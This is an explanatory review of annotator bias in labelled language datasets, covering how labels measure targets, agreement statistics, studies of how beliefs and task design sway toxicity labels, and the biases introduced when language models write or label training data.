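# Annotator bias in language data, and whether synthetic data removes it or moves it

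## What labels measure, and what it means for them to be biased

Annotator bias is a consistent slant in labelled data that comes from who labelled it or how they were asked to do so. It matters because developers train and test most language technology on labelled data. A filter for abusive comments learns from comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless, and a fact-checking system learns from claims they have marked as true or false. Each annotator has their own understanding of what a label such as "toxic" means. Random differences in understanding tend to cancel out, but a slant that annotators share carries over into the dataset.

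Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. They write texts for datasets, label texts, and often do both. This may remove human bias, carry it over from the text the models were trained on, or replace it with a new bias. To tell which has happened, we need to be clear about what a label measures.

### How a labelled dataset comes about

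Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers with experience of the work, and found much the same four stages across disciplines. A team first designs the task: it collects texts, or has people write them, and draws up a codebook, which holds the definitions and rules for the labels. It then recruits annotators and has several of them label each text. An annotator may be a specialist, a crowd worker or a language model. Next the team checks quality, usually by measuring how often the annotators agree, and finally it settles on the labels it will publish. The commonest way to settle is a majority vote. The winner becomes the gold label, the single answer that users of the dataset treat as correct. (Harvey and colleagues keep "gold" mainly for expert labels and call voted ones "silver".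 Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "gold" for the voted label, and so do most dataset papers.)

Small decisions during annotation change what the labels record. One of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had coded trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes about women. Interruptions broke up the exchanges, and the coders could not tell whether to count a remark once or several times. The team enlarged the unit of text to raise agreement, but this meant that a remark made three times counted only once.

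Combining annotators' votes can also produce odd labels. In 2020 a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon had people tag 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions from a list of 28, and kept an emotion if at least two annotators had chosen it. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski cites the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators gave it five different sets of labels. Only "approval" appeared twice, so it became the consensus label, although three of the five had not chosen it. A model trained on the consensus labels then predicted them better than 87% of the individual annotators did. In Kucharski's reading, such a model has at best learned the team's rule for combining votes, which is different from learning what people feel.

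### Mental models, noise and bias

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare labelling to answering a survey. In the standard account from survey research, answering a question means understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to one of the available answers. People can differ at the first step because they interpret the question's wording differently from one another and from its writer. An annotator's mental model is their own working idea of what a label means and which cases it covers. A codebook should align these mental models, but survey respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they believe they already understand the concept, as nearly everybody does with "funny", "true" and "toxic".

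Some labeling errors are noise, meaning they have no consistent direction. An annotator who misreads a sentence or loses concentration could as easily have erred the other way. Noise is common. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite work on four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. Other errors consistently go in one direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the examples of a language model that scores texts higher than people do and one that makes more mistakes on the language of certain demographic groups. A consistent error is annotator bias when it comes from who the annotators are or how they encounter the question.

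Annotators can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Plank coined the term "human label variation" for cases where careful people read a text differently, or have different tastes, and more than one answer is defensible. For example, when someone who is asked whether everything is ok replies "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators could reasonably label the reply as a yes or a no. Plank separates such cases from mistakes caused by inattention, but the two look the same in a table of labels. If two annotators disagree about a joke, they may have different senses of humour, or one of them may not have been paying attention.

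### Three possible targets

To call labels biased is to compare them with something. That something is the target, and there are three main candidates.

The target can be an external fact. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that hundreds of people at a livestock competition had guessed the weight of an ox. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Weighing the ox gave a correct answer that did not depend on the guesses.

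Labels can measure whether a text fits a written definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this the prescriptive approach in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. For example, a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs labels that follow the policy, regardless of what annotators personally think of a post.

Labels can also record the judgements of a named population, which Röttger and colleagues call the descriptive approach. The labels then work as a survey, and the spread of answers is part of the result. The population may be all adults in a country, the users of one website, or even a single person, as when an investment firm wants a model to label news the way its own economist would.

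Calling labels biased has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the labels are supposed to measure. Suppose that 30% of a group of annotators mark a certain insult between friends as toxic. If the codebook counts every insult as toxic, the group is too lenient. If the target is the opinion of the site's users, and 30% of them would object, the same labels are accurate. If the target is whether the insulted person left the conversation, the labels can't be judged without checking whether that person left.

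| Label | Natural target | What bias would look like |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | External fact | Annotators accept false claims more readily when the claims favour one side |
| Toxic, for enforcing rules | Written definition | Annotators apply a stricter or looser standard than the written one |
| Toxic, for studying opinion | Judgements of a named population | The annotators' answers differ from those the population would give |
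| Funny | Judgements of a named population | The annotators' tastes differ from the audience's |

Truth is the clearest of these cases because there is a fact to label, although annotators rarely have direct access to it and often label what they can find out or already believe. Toxicity can be judged by a written definition or by people's reactions, and much confusion comes from datasets whose makers never chose between the two. There is little to judge humour by except people's reactions. A codebook could define puns or incongruity, but its labels would record only those features, which some people find funny and others do not. A humour label therefore needs to specify who finds the text funny.

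Röttger and colleagues showed how much the choice matters by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and pairs of annotators agreed on average 73.9% of the time. The second group had detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time, about the same as the first group. These figures don't show which labels are best. The second group's labels would suit a moderation team but would be a poor guide to what people think.

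Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of a population's opinion on a single text takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators. They mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 texts. Most datasets have a handful of annotators per text, and a majority vote then discards any disagreement among them, so a joke that 40% of the audience loves is labeled "not funny".

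### A rating as a sum

A simple model, with a long history in psychology and survey research, makes it possible to say which errors will go away with more annotators. It treats a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = item's value + annotator's leaning + annotator-by-item reaction + noise

The item's value is whatever the target assigns to the text. The leaning is an annotator's general tendency to rate high or low. The reaction is this annotator's response to this particular text, beyond the leaning. Noise is the rest of the label, which would differ on another day.

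Suppose a pun would get an average rating of 3.0 on a five-point scale from its target audience. One annotator's generosity adds 0.4, their dislike of puns subtracts 1.2, and their tiredness subtracts 0.2, so they rate it 2.0. For yes-or-no labels, the same kind of sum determines the probability of each answer.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) set out a fuller version in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, with examples of its parts. There is a stable difference between annotators when a person with medical knowledge keeps marking a claim about vitamin D and fractures as true and a second person keeps marking it false. Someone who correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true, and later marks it false, has produced noise. When one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, they read the item differently. Whether that last difference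 is an error depends on the target. At least one of them is wrong if the target is a written definition, but both may be reporting accurately if the target is the judgements of a population. In that case, the reaction term is part of what the survey is meant to measure.

Averaging over annotators affects these parts unequally. If n annotators each rate a text once, the noise in their mean has 1/n the variance of the noise in a single rating. Their individual leanings and reactions also even out, but only towards the average of the pool the annotators come from. If the joke depends on a television programme that the audience remembers, and all the annotators are twenty-year-olds who rate it 0.8 lower on average because they miss the reference, their mean rating will settle at 2.2. Adding a thousand more twenty-year-olds would make that mean more precise without bringing it closer to 3.0.

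Asking the same annotator repeatedly helps even less, since repetition removes only the noise. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, worked this out for language models as raters, using simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. A coefficient from 0 to 1 measured how well the ranking of the texts would carry over to other acceptable prompts and models. It was 0.74 for one rating by one model, 0.78 for five runs of the same model and prompt, and 0.88 for four ratings spread over two models and two prompts. The exact figures depend on the error sizes Kishore put into the simulation, but the ordering should hold wherever ratings vary more between models than between runs of the same model.

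Real labels seem to contain all the parts. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed their own and each other's labels and explanations. The main source of error depended on which judgement was treated as correct. With the group's consensus as the target, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). With each annotator's own later verdict as the target, they varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four annotators are very few for estimates like these. Chew and colleagues also warn that a stable pattern of disagreement may not reflect a real difference of perspective, since two annotators may agree with each other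 because they share a crude shortcut, such as counting the words that two sentences have in common.

### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose three annotators choose between two labels for each item, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time.

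If all three annotators instead mislabel the same 20% of items, perhaps because they all mistake a certain dialect for rudeness, each is still right 80% of the time, and so is the majority vote. Adding more annotators who make the same mistake would not improve its accuracy.

In most real cases, annotators probably share some mistakes and make others independently. If they all make the same mistake on 10% of the items and make independent mistakes on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall, a majority vote of three is right about 87% of the time. Adding more annotators brings the vote closer to 90%, but never above it.

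### Agreement and validity

A team needs the right answers to compute any of these percentages, but not to compute how often annotators agree, so agreement has become the standard measure of quality. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide because some agreement happens by chance. If 95% of the texts belong to one class, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time.

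Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Artstein and Poesio (2008) give a worked example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both say "statement" for 20 and both say "request" for 50, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first annotator used "statement" 30% of the time and the second 40%. If they had assigned labels at those rates without looking at the utterances, they would be expected to agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the utterances. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a version of kappa for larger groups, the 73.9% agreement in Röttger and colleagues' first group is only 0.20, while the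 93.7% agreement in the group with detailed guidelines is 0.78.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the 100 utterances, it is about 0.34. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, with items that some annotators skipped, and with ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

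Both coefficients measure reliability, which is whether repeating the labelling would produce the same labels. They don't measure validity, which is whether the labels match the target. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid. Similarly, Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses who share a prejudice may agree completely and still be wrong.

In the majority-vote example, the annotators who agree less produce more accurate gold labels. Any two of the independent annotators agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which gives a kappa of 0.36 if the two labels are equally common. Many reviewers would reject a dataset with that kappa, although its gold labels are 89.6% correct. The annotators who share a wrong idea have a kappa of 1, and their gold labels are 80% correct.

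Asking annotators the same questions again does not expose a misconception they share. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) propose combining agreement between annotators with each annotator's consistency over time. This helps to separate differences of perspective, where people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, from ambiguous or difficult items, where they also change their own answers. But annotators who share a stable misconception agree with each other and with themselves, so their labels would be classed as good data.

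Working conditions can also produce agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports that crowd workers often suppress their own reading of a text because an employer may refuse to pay for answers that deviate from its instructions. The review is a polemic against the idea of a single correct label, and it goes too far for questions that have a factual answer. Its point about pay still applies to those questions, because a worker who guesses what the employer expects increases agreement whether or not the expected answer is correct.

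When a model is trained on labels, errors that annotators share do more damage than random ones. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated data for which they knew the correct labels, corrupted the labels in different ways, and trained a neural network on the result. When the corruption was random, the network was largely unaffected and scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test scores were too high because the test labels contained the same mistake. When the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, the threshold that many researchers in the field took as a guarantee of quality.

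Kishore's simulation shows a similar problem. Kishore set the simulated language models, but not the simulated human raters, to give longer texts extra credit. Repeat runs of the same model and prompt had alphas of .91 to .94, and the combined model score correlated at .88 with the human average, so neither measure revealed the bias. It showed up when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text. The models added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Finding this kind of bias takes evidence from outside the pool of annotators and some idea of what to look for.

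### Two jobs for a language model

Harvey and colleagues count both judging existing texts and producing new ones as annotation, and a language model can do either job. Synthetic text is text written by a model, and synthetic labels are labels assigned by a model, regardless of who did the other job. Bias enters at a different place in each case.

When a model assigns the labels, its leanings and reactions replace those of a group of people. If a single model labels 100,000 texts, its systematic errors run through the whole dataset because there are no other annotators to outvote it. Using several models makes a larger pool, but they may not be very independent, since they have learned from much of the same text. The texts don't change, so anyone who doubts the labels can have people relabel a sample.

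When a model writes the texts, it affects which kinds of text the dataset contains. The dataset can be slanted even if every label is correct, for example if the model produces thousands of crude insults and hardly any veiled ones. Kappa and alpha cannot detect this because they measure agreement only on the texts annotators were given.

A model in effect both writes and labels the text when a developer asks it for a hundred toxic comments and records "toxic" as the label of whatever comes back. How the model represents toxicity then determines both the text and the label, and nobody has checked that the label fits the text. People can correct the labels afterwards, but the dataset will still lack the kinds of comment that the model never wrote.

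## How an annotator's beliefs and instructions shape a label

An annotator labeling the post "Where is white history month?" as toxic or not toxic goes through the same steps as someone answering a survey question. They interpret the post, which could be a naive question or a complaint about Black History Month. They recall some idea of what "toxic" covers, perhaps from the codebook, an example in the instructions or their own experience. Then they decide whether the post is bad enough to count, which means setting a threshold, and choose an answer.

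Different influences act at different steps. Knowledge matters most for interpretation. An annotator who has often seen this question used as a taunt will read it differently from one who hasn't. Beliefs and identity affect what a person thinks toxicity is and how much of it they tolerate, at least where the codebook leaves room. Screen design and tiredness matter more at the last step, because people take shortcuts when they answer. Eckman and colleagues list several from survey research, such as choosing the first answer that seems good enough or the one that avoids follow-up questions. The order of the posts can also move the threshold, since a mildly hateful post may look harmless after a very hateful one.

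Nobody can tell from a label alone whether it reflects how the annotator read the post or where they set the threshold for toxicity. Suppose annotators rate harm from 0 to 10. Ana reads a post as a complaint, rates its harm at 6 and calls anything above 5 toxic, so she labels it toxic. Ben has the same threshold but reads the post as a naive question and rates its harm at 2. Carla reads and rates it as Ana does, but only calls a post toxic from 8 upwards. Ben and Carla both answer "not toxic". Explaining the background of the post might change Ben's label but wouldn't change Carla's. Hers would change if a codebook set the threshold that Ana and Ben already use, which would leave Ben's label as it is.

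### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how annotators' beliefs affect toxicity labels by having 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, including one about white history month. Five were in African American English, without swearing or prejudice. The other five contained swear words but attacked nobody, such as one about mosquito bites. The researchers gave no definition of toxicity because they wanted the annotators' own perceptions. After rating the posts, the annotators filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes.

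The table shows how strongly some of the annotators' characteristics were associated with finding the anti-Black posts offensive. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. The measure d is the gap between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The last column, calculated from these effect sizes, is the share of the variation in annotators' average ratings that each characteristic accounts for on its own. The shares overlap, so they can't be added up.

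| Characteristic | Effect size | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality, resenting minorities) | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender (women rated higher) | d = 0.32 | 2–3% |
| Race (Black annotators rated higher) | d = 0.30 | 1% |

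Beliefs predict the ratings far better than demographic groups do. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the annotators were Black, but with equal groups it would still be only about 2%. Black annotators gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58% of the time.

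The effect of politics also depended on the kind of post. Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but they found the swearing more offensive (r = 0.17). A higher threshold for calling things offensive would have lowered both ratings, so this can't be a general leaning and belongs to the annotator-by-item reaction, the part of a rating that depends on which annotator is reading which post. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated posts in African American English as only slightly more racist (r = 0.09, under 1% of the variation), and Black and white annotators did not reliably differ in how offensive they found these posts.

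Sap and colleagues then moved closer to normal working conditions, with 173 annotators rating 571 posts from existing datasets and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives now rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist, although some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. Sap and colleagues also ran what they call a pilot check on Perspective, a widely used commercial system that scores toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

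These are correlations, and one of them arises partly because the study measured the same opinion twice. One of the 15 posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and the racism questionnaire measures whether people deny racial inequality. Someone who agrees with the post will probably score high on the questionnaire and is unlikely to call the post racist. The study still shows that labels reflect annotators' opinions, which is what matters to anyone using the data, but it is weaker evidence that people have different general ideas of toxicity.

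### Ideology, knowledge and vague sentences

Sap and colleagues asked people what they thought of a post. Beliefs might matter less when the question is what a text says, and van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose truth is it anyway?*. They registered their hypotheses, ran an experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands, and repeated it with 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements by political parties and said whether the party was in favour of something, against it or taking no stance.

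The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw a clear or a vague sentence, and whether it named the party or replaced it with "X". In one clear sentence, for example, Republicans say that immigration should be made more difficult, while in a vague one they say that many immigrants are crossing the border.

With clear sentences, nearly everyone gave the right answer. The distance between a participant's politics and the party's made practically no difference. In the Netherlands, its estimated effect on the chance of a correct answer was 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other measures of ideology, such as whether the participant had voted for the party, didn't reveal a bias either.

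Most participants read a stance into vague sentences, although by a strict linguistic standard these sentences express none. Here ideological distance did have some effect, roughly 10 percentage points in the Netherlands and 5 in the United States. But the two effects ran in opposite directions and appeared under different scoring rules. The more lenient rule, which accepts a reasonable guess at what the party meant, was not in the registered plan. These problems make the results weak evidence for an ideological bias.

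The evidence on political knowledge is also mixed. Van der Velden and colleagues expected people who knew more about politics to read more into vague sentences, since they could fill in the party's position from memory. Their overall test did not support this, although their summary of the results gives knowledge a larger role. Well-informed participants were more often right in the Netherlands and less often right in the United States.

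People's knowledge of the party seems to have affected their answers. Van der Velden and colleagues cite earlier Austrian research in which coders were more likely to see a sentence as favouring immigration if it came from a left-wing party. In their own data, vagueness cut the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points when the party was named and by 30 when it was hidden. But hiding the name did not shrink the differences between participants of different ideologies. The most likely explanation is that people on all sides used the party's name as a clue to what the sentence meant.

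So ideology had little effect on how people read plain political statements, at least for the four topics tested in each country. Whether it affects their judgement of what is true is a separate question, discussed later with fact-checking.

### Do annotators differ in stable ways?

If annotators have their own mental models, each should lean the same way across many items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such habits in VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also explained each label in their own words. One annotator chose "neither" most often and "follows" least often, and another was the most inclined to choose "contradicts". Agreement between any two annotators was modest, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41.

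Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which of the four annotators had produced a given label and explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 50% of the time using simple features of the writing, such as its length and words like "might", and 57% of the time using a numerical summary of the label and explanation, with the content of the sentence pair largely removed. When it received the average of 50 such summaries from the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

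That is good evidence that the annotators had stable habits, but many may be writing habits. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and a classifier can use length to recognise an annotator without learning what that person counts as a contradiction. The differences in how often the annotators chose each label are more relevant here, but they come from only four people.

Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, by the kind of reasoning they used. Annotators who reasoned in the same way tended to choose the same label, but annotators who chose the same label agreed less on the reasoning. High agreement on labels can therefore hide different understandings of the task, which may lead annotators to label the next batch of texts differently.

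The finding Xu and Jurgens cite, that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, seems to suggest the opposite. It comes from an experiment in *Consistency is Key*, which Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues published in its final form in November 2025. They had crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. Thirty people started and 16 finished. The next table compares how often these people agreed with themselves and with each other.

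| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

The 25% figure shouldn't be applied to datasets in general, because the researchers deliberately picked items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and people are presumably more consistent on easy ones. But the result does not rest on this small group alone. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had already found 74.5% self-agreement for hate speech over a similar interval.

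An annotator can be inconsistent on single items and still have a stable leaning. Someone who would call a borderline post offensive 85% of the time will, if asked twice, give two different answers about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255). Averaging enough answers reveals the leaning, as it did with the groups of 50 in VariErr.

The gaps in the table show roughly how much the choice of annotator matters. For offensive language, asking a different person changed the label only 6 points more often than asking the same person again. So on contested posts, much of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals labelling inconsistently. The gap was largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same task as in VariErr.

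The experiment did not support the proposal in *Consistency is Key* to use these two kinds of agreement to tell differences of perspective from ambiguous items. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their categories did not predict either kind of agreement. The researchers barely agreed with each other on some tasks, with a kappa as low as 0.02.

### Bias that comes from the task

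Task designers can also bias labels, for instance through the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of test questions written by crowd workers and identified the most common word pattern in each dataset's instruction examples. On average, 73% of the examples followed this pattern, as did about 60% of the workers' questions. In a set of questions about how long events last, every example contained "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions.

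That could be the natural way to ask about duration. To find out, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions with and without seeing the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For another dataset, "what is the name" fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. So some of the repetition came from the task, but the examples added a lot to it, though ten students are too few to say precisely how much.

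On a standard accuracy measure, smaller models trained on the full datasets scored 56.4 out of 100 on questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. Test scores on such data therefore partly reflect how well a model has learned the designers' favourite phrasing.

Parmar and colleagues studied people who write texts, so their figures may not apply to people who label them. But Eckman and colleagues report a similar effect in surveys, where respondents tend to leave out less common examples of something when the question lists only common ones. A codebook that illustrates toxicity only with slurs might likewise lead annotators to miss veiled insults.

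*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) directly tests how screen design affects labelling. It randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of one task. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Only the layout and order of the questions differed.

| How annotators answered | Tweets marked offensive | Tweets marked as hate speech |
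|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Each version collected about 9,000 judgements on each question, so the gap between the lowest and highest rates of hate speech is nearly 600 labels. Annotators were randomly assigned to versions, so apart from sampling error, the design must have caused the differences. If the target is a single rate of hate speech for these tweets, most of the five designs must have missed it, and we can't tell from the labels which came closest.

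The single screen, where annotators ticked whatever applied, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Survey researchers see the same effect with tick-all-that-apply questions, because people tick an option or two and stop thinking about the rest. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they marked fewer tweets for whichever category came second, which is consistent with fatigue.

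The effect on models was smaller. Kern and colleagues trained a language model on each set of labels and tested it on labels from all five versions. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels averaged 77% accuracy over the two classes, and the other four models averaged 79% to 80%.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises later experiments by Jacob Beck, who also worked on this one. In one, annotators became slightly less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. They may have been tired, or earlier tweets may have made later ones look mild, but the study couldn't separate these explanations. In another, people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer labels when reporting an error also meant supplying the right value, which suggests that even a little extra work can make someone more likely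 to accept a label.

Working conditions might influence labels more than tiredness does. Developers use people's comparisons of pairs of chatbot answers to train a reward model, which scores answers and helps to train the chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators who make these comparisons under lasting strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that comfort and validate.

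If a fraction f of the comparisons come from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove that shift.

These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and say they have no direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove disturbing material from websites. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require records of individual annotators' work, which companies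 don't publish. Their other predictions concern how finished chatbots behave, but a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose, so warmth alone wouldn't confirm the hypothesis.

### From group averages to mental models

The causal evidence is much better for task design than for annotators' characteristics, because researchers can randomly assign a screen layout but not a belief or a background. Beck reports, for example, that among US residents, people whose first language isn't English marked fewer tweets as hateful. They may have missed slang or sarcasm, or they may have understood the tweets and had different standards. The first would be a problem of knowledge and the second a difference in mental models, and they would need different remedies.

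Findings on annotators' demographics are also inconsistent. Beck lists some toxicity studies that found clear gender differences and others that found hardly any. Age and gender differences also appear in humour ratings. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographic characteristics don't reliably explain labels on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. Giving a model information about annotators' demographics may do little to help it predict their labels. Xu and Jurgens also cite work in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did, which fits Sap and colleagues' results.

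Recruiting a demographically balanced group is therefore an unreliable way to balance the beliefs that affect labels. Asking annotators about those beliefs directly would be better, and it need not take long. Sap and colleagues used a single question for each attitude in their study of 571 posts.

Even an attitude questionnaire measures mental models only indirectly. It can show that someone values free speech, but not whether they think "toxic" covers swearing among friends. A direct test would ask annotators what they think the label covers, try to change that idea, and check whether their labels change to match. There is evidence for the later steps. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and other colleagues, which Beck describes, annotators labelled fewer posts as toxic when instructed to consider the writer's dialect and racial or ethnic background. This shows that instructions can change labels,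 but researchers would need to ask annotators what idea they started with. Survey researchers routinely ask such questions in cognitive interviewing, where they may spend weeks or months testing and rewording questions until most people understand them in the same way. Eckman and colleagues suggest that designers of labelling tasks should do the same.

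## What changes when a language model writes the examples

Instructions matter even more when annotators write the texts themselves, as the question writers in Parmar and colleagues' study did. The best-studied case is natural language inference, VariErr's task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" is accurate, then "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true (contradiction).

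For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, Samuel Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each label therefore existed before its text, as it does when a developer asks a language model for a hundred toxic comments.

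### Writing habits that give away the label

After writing dozens of false captions, a worker who wants to finish quickly will probably have a routine, such as saying that everyone is asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. The labels are correct, but a classifier trained on these captions can learn that "sleeping" means contradiction and ignore the original caption. A pattern like this, which lets a classifier predict the label without the intended reasoning, is called an annotation artefact.

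In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict SNLI labels from only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Workers tended to write true captions by making words more general ("animal" for "dog"), possible ones by adding a purpose or a detail, and false ones by adding words like "nobody". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, where the sample caption about animals outdoors contains two of the words that most strongly indicate entailment in the finished dataset.

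Systems that saw both sentences benefited from the artefacts too. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on the whole test set, but only 72.7% on the pairs that the second-sentence classifier got wrong. Researchers were still working around these artefacts in 2026, when *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* described a training method that gives less weight to pairs with strong artefacts.

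Individual writers also leave traces. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that a classifier could often recognise a dataset's most prolific writers from their text. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person had written 24% of the examples. For each of five groups of five less prolific writers, Geva and colleagues trained a model without the group's questions and then tested it on them. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop was large in every group.

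Some people may simply write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved a small share of a prolific writer's questions into the training data, and accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had apparently needed training examples from that writer. In MultiNLI, a larger inference dataset with 380 writers, this made hardly any difference.

A dataset from one language model has, in effect, a single writer. If the same model also writes the test set, it can't be used to measure how much a classifier depends on patterns in that model's writing.

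### The same instructions, given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions, including the captions about the dogs, to OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a small model from Mistral. Each produced about 134,000 sentence pairs for training. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used to build classifiers, to guess the label from the second sentence alone. BERT was right 72% of the time on the crowd workers' sentences and 86% to 96% of the time on the language models' sentences.

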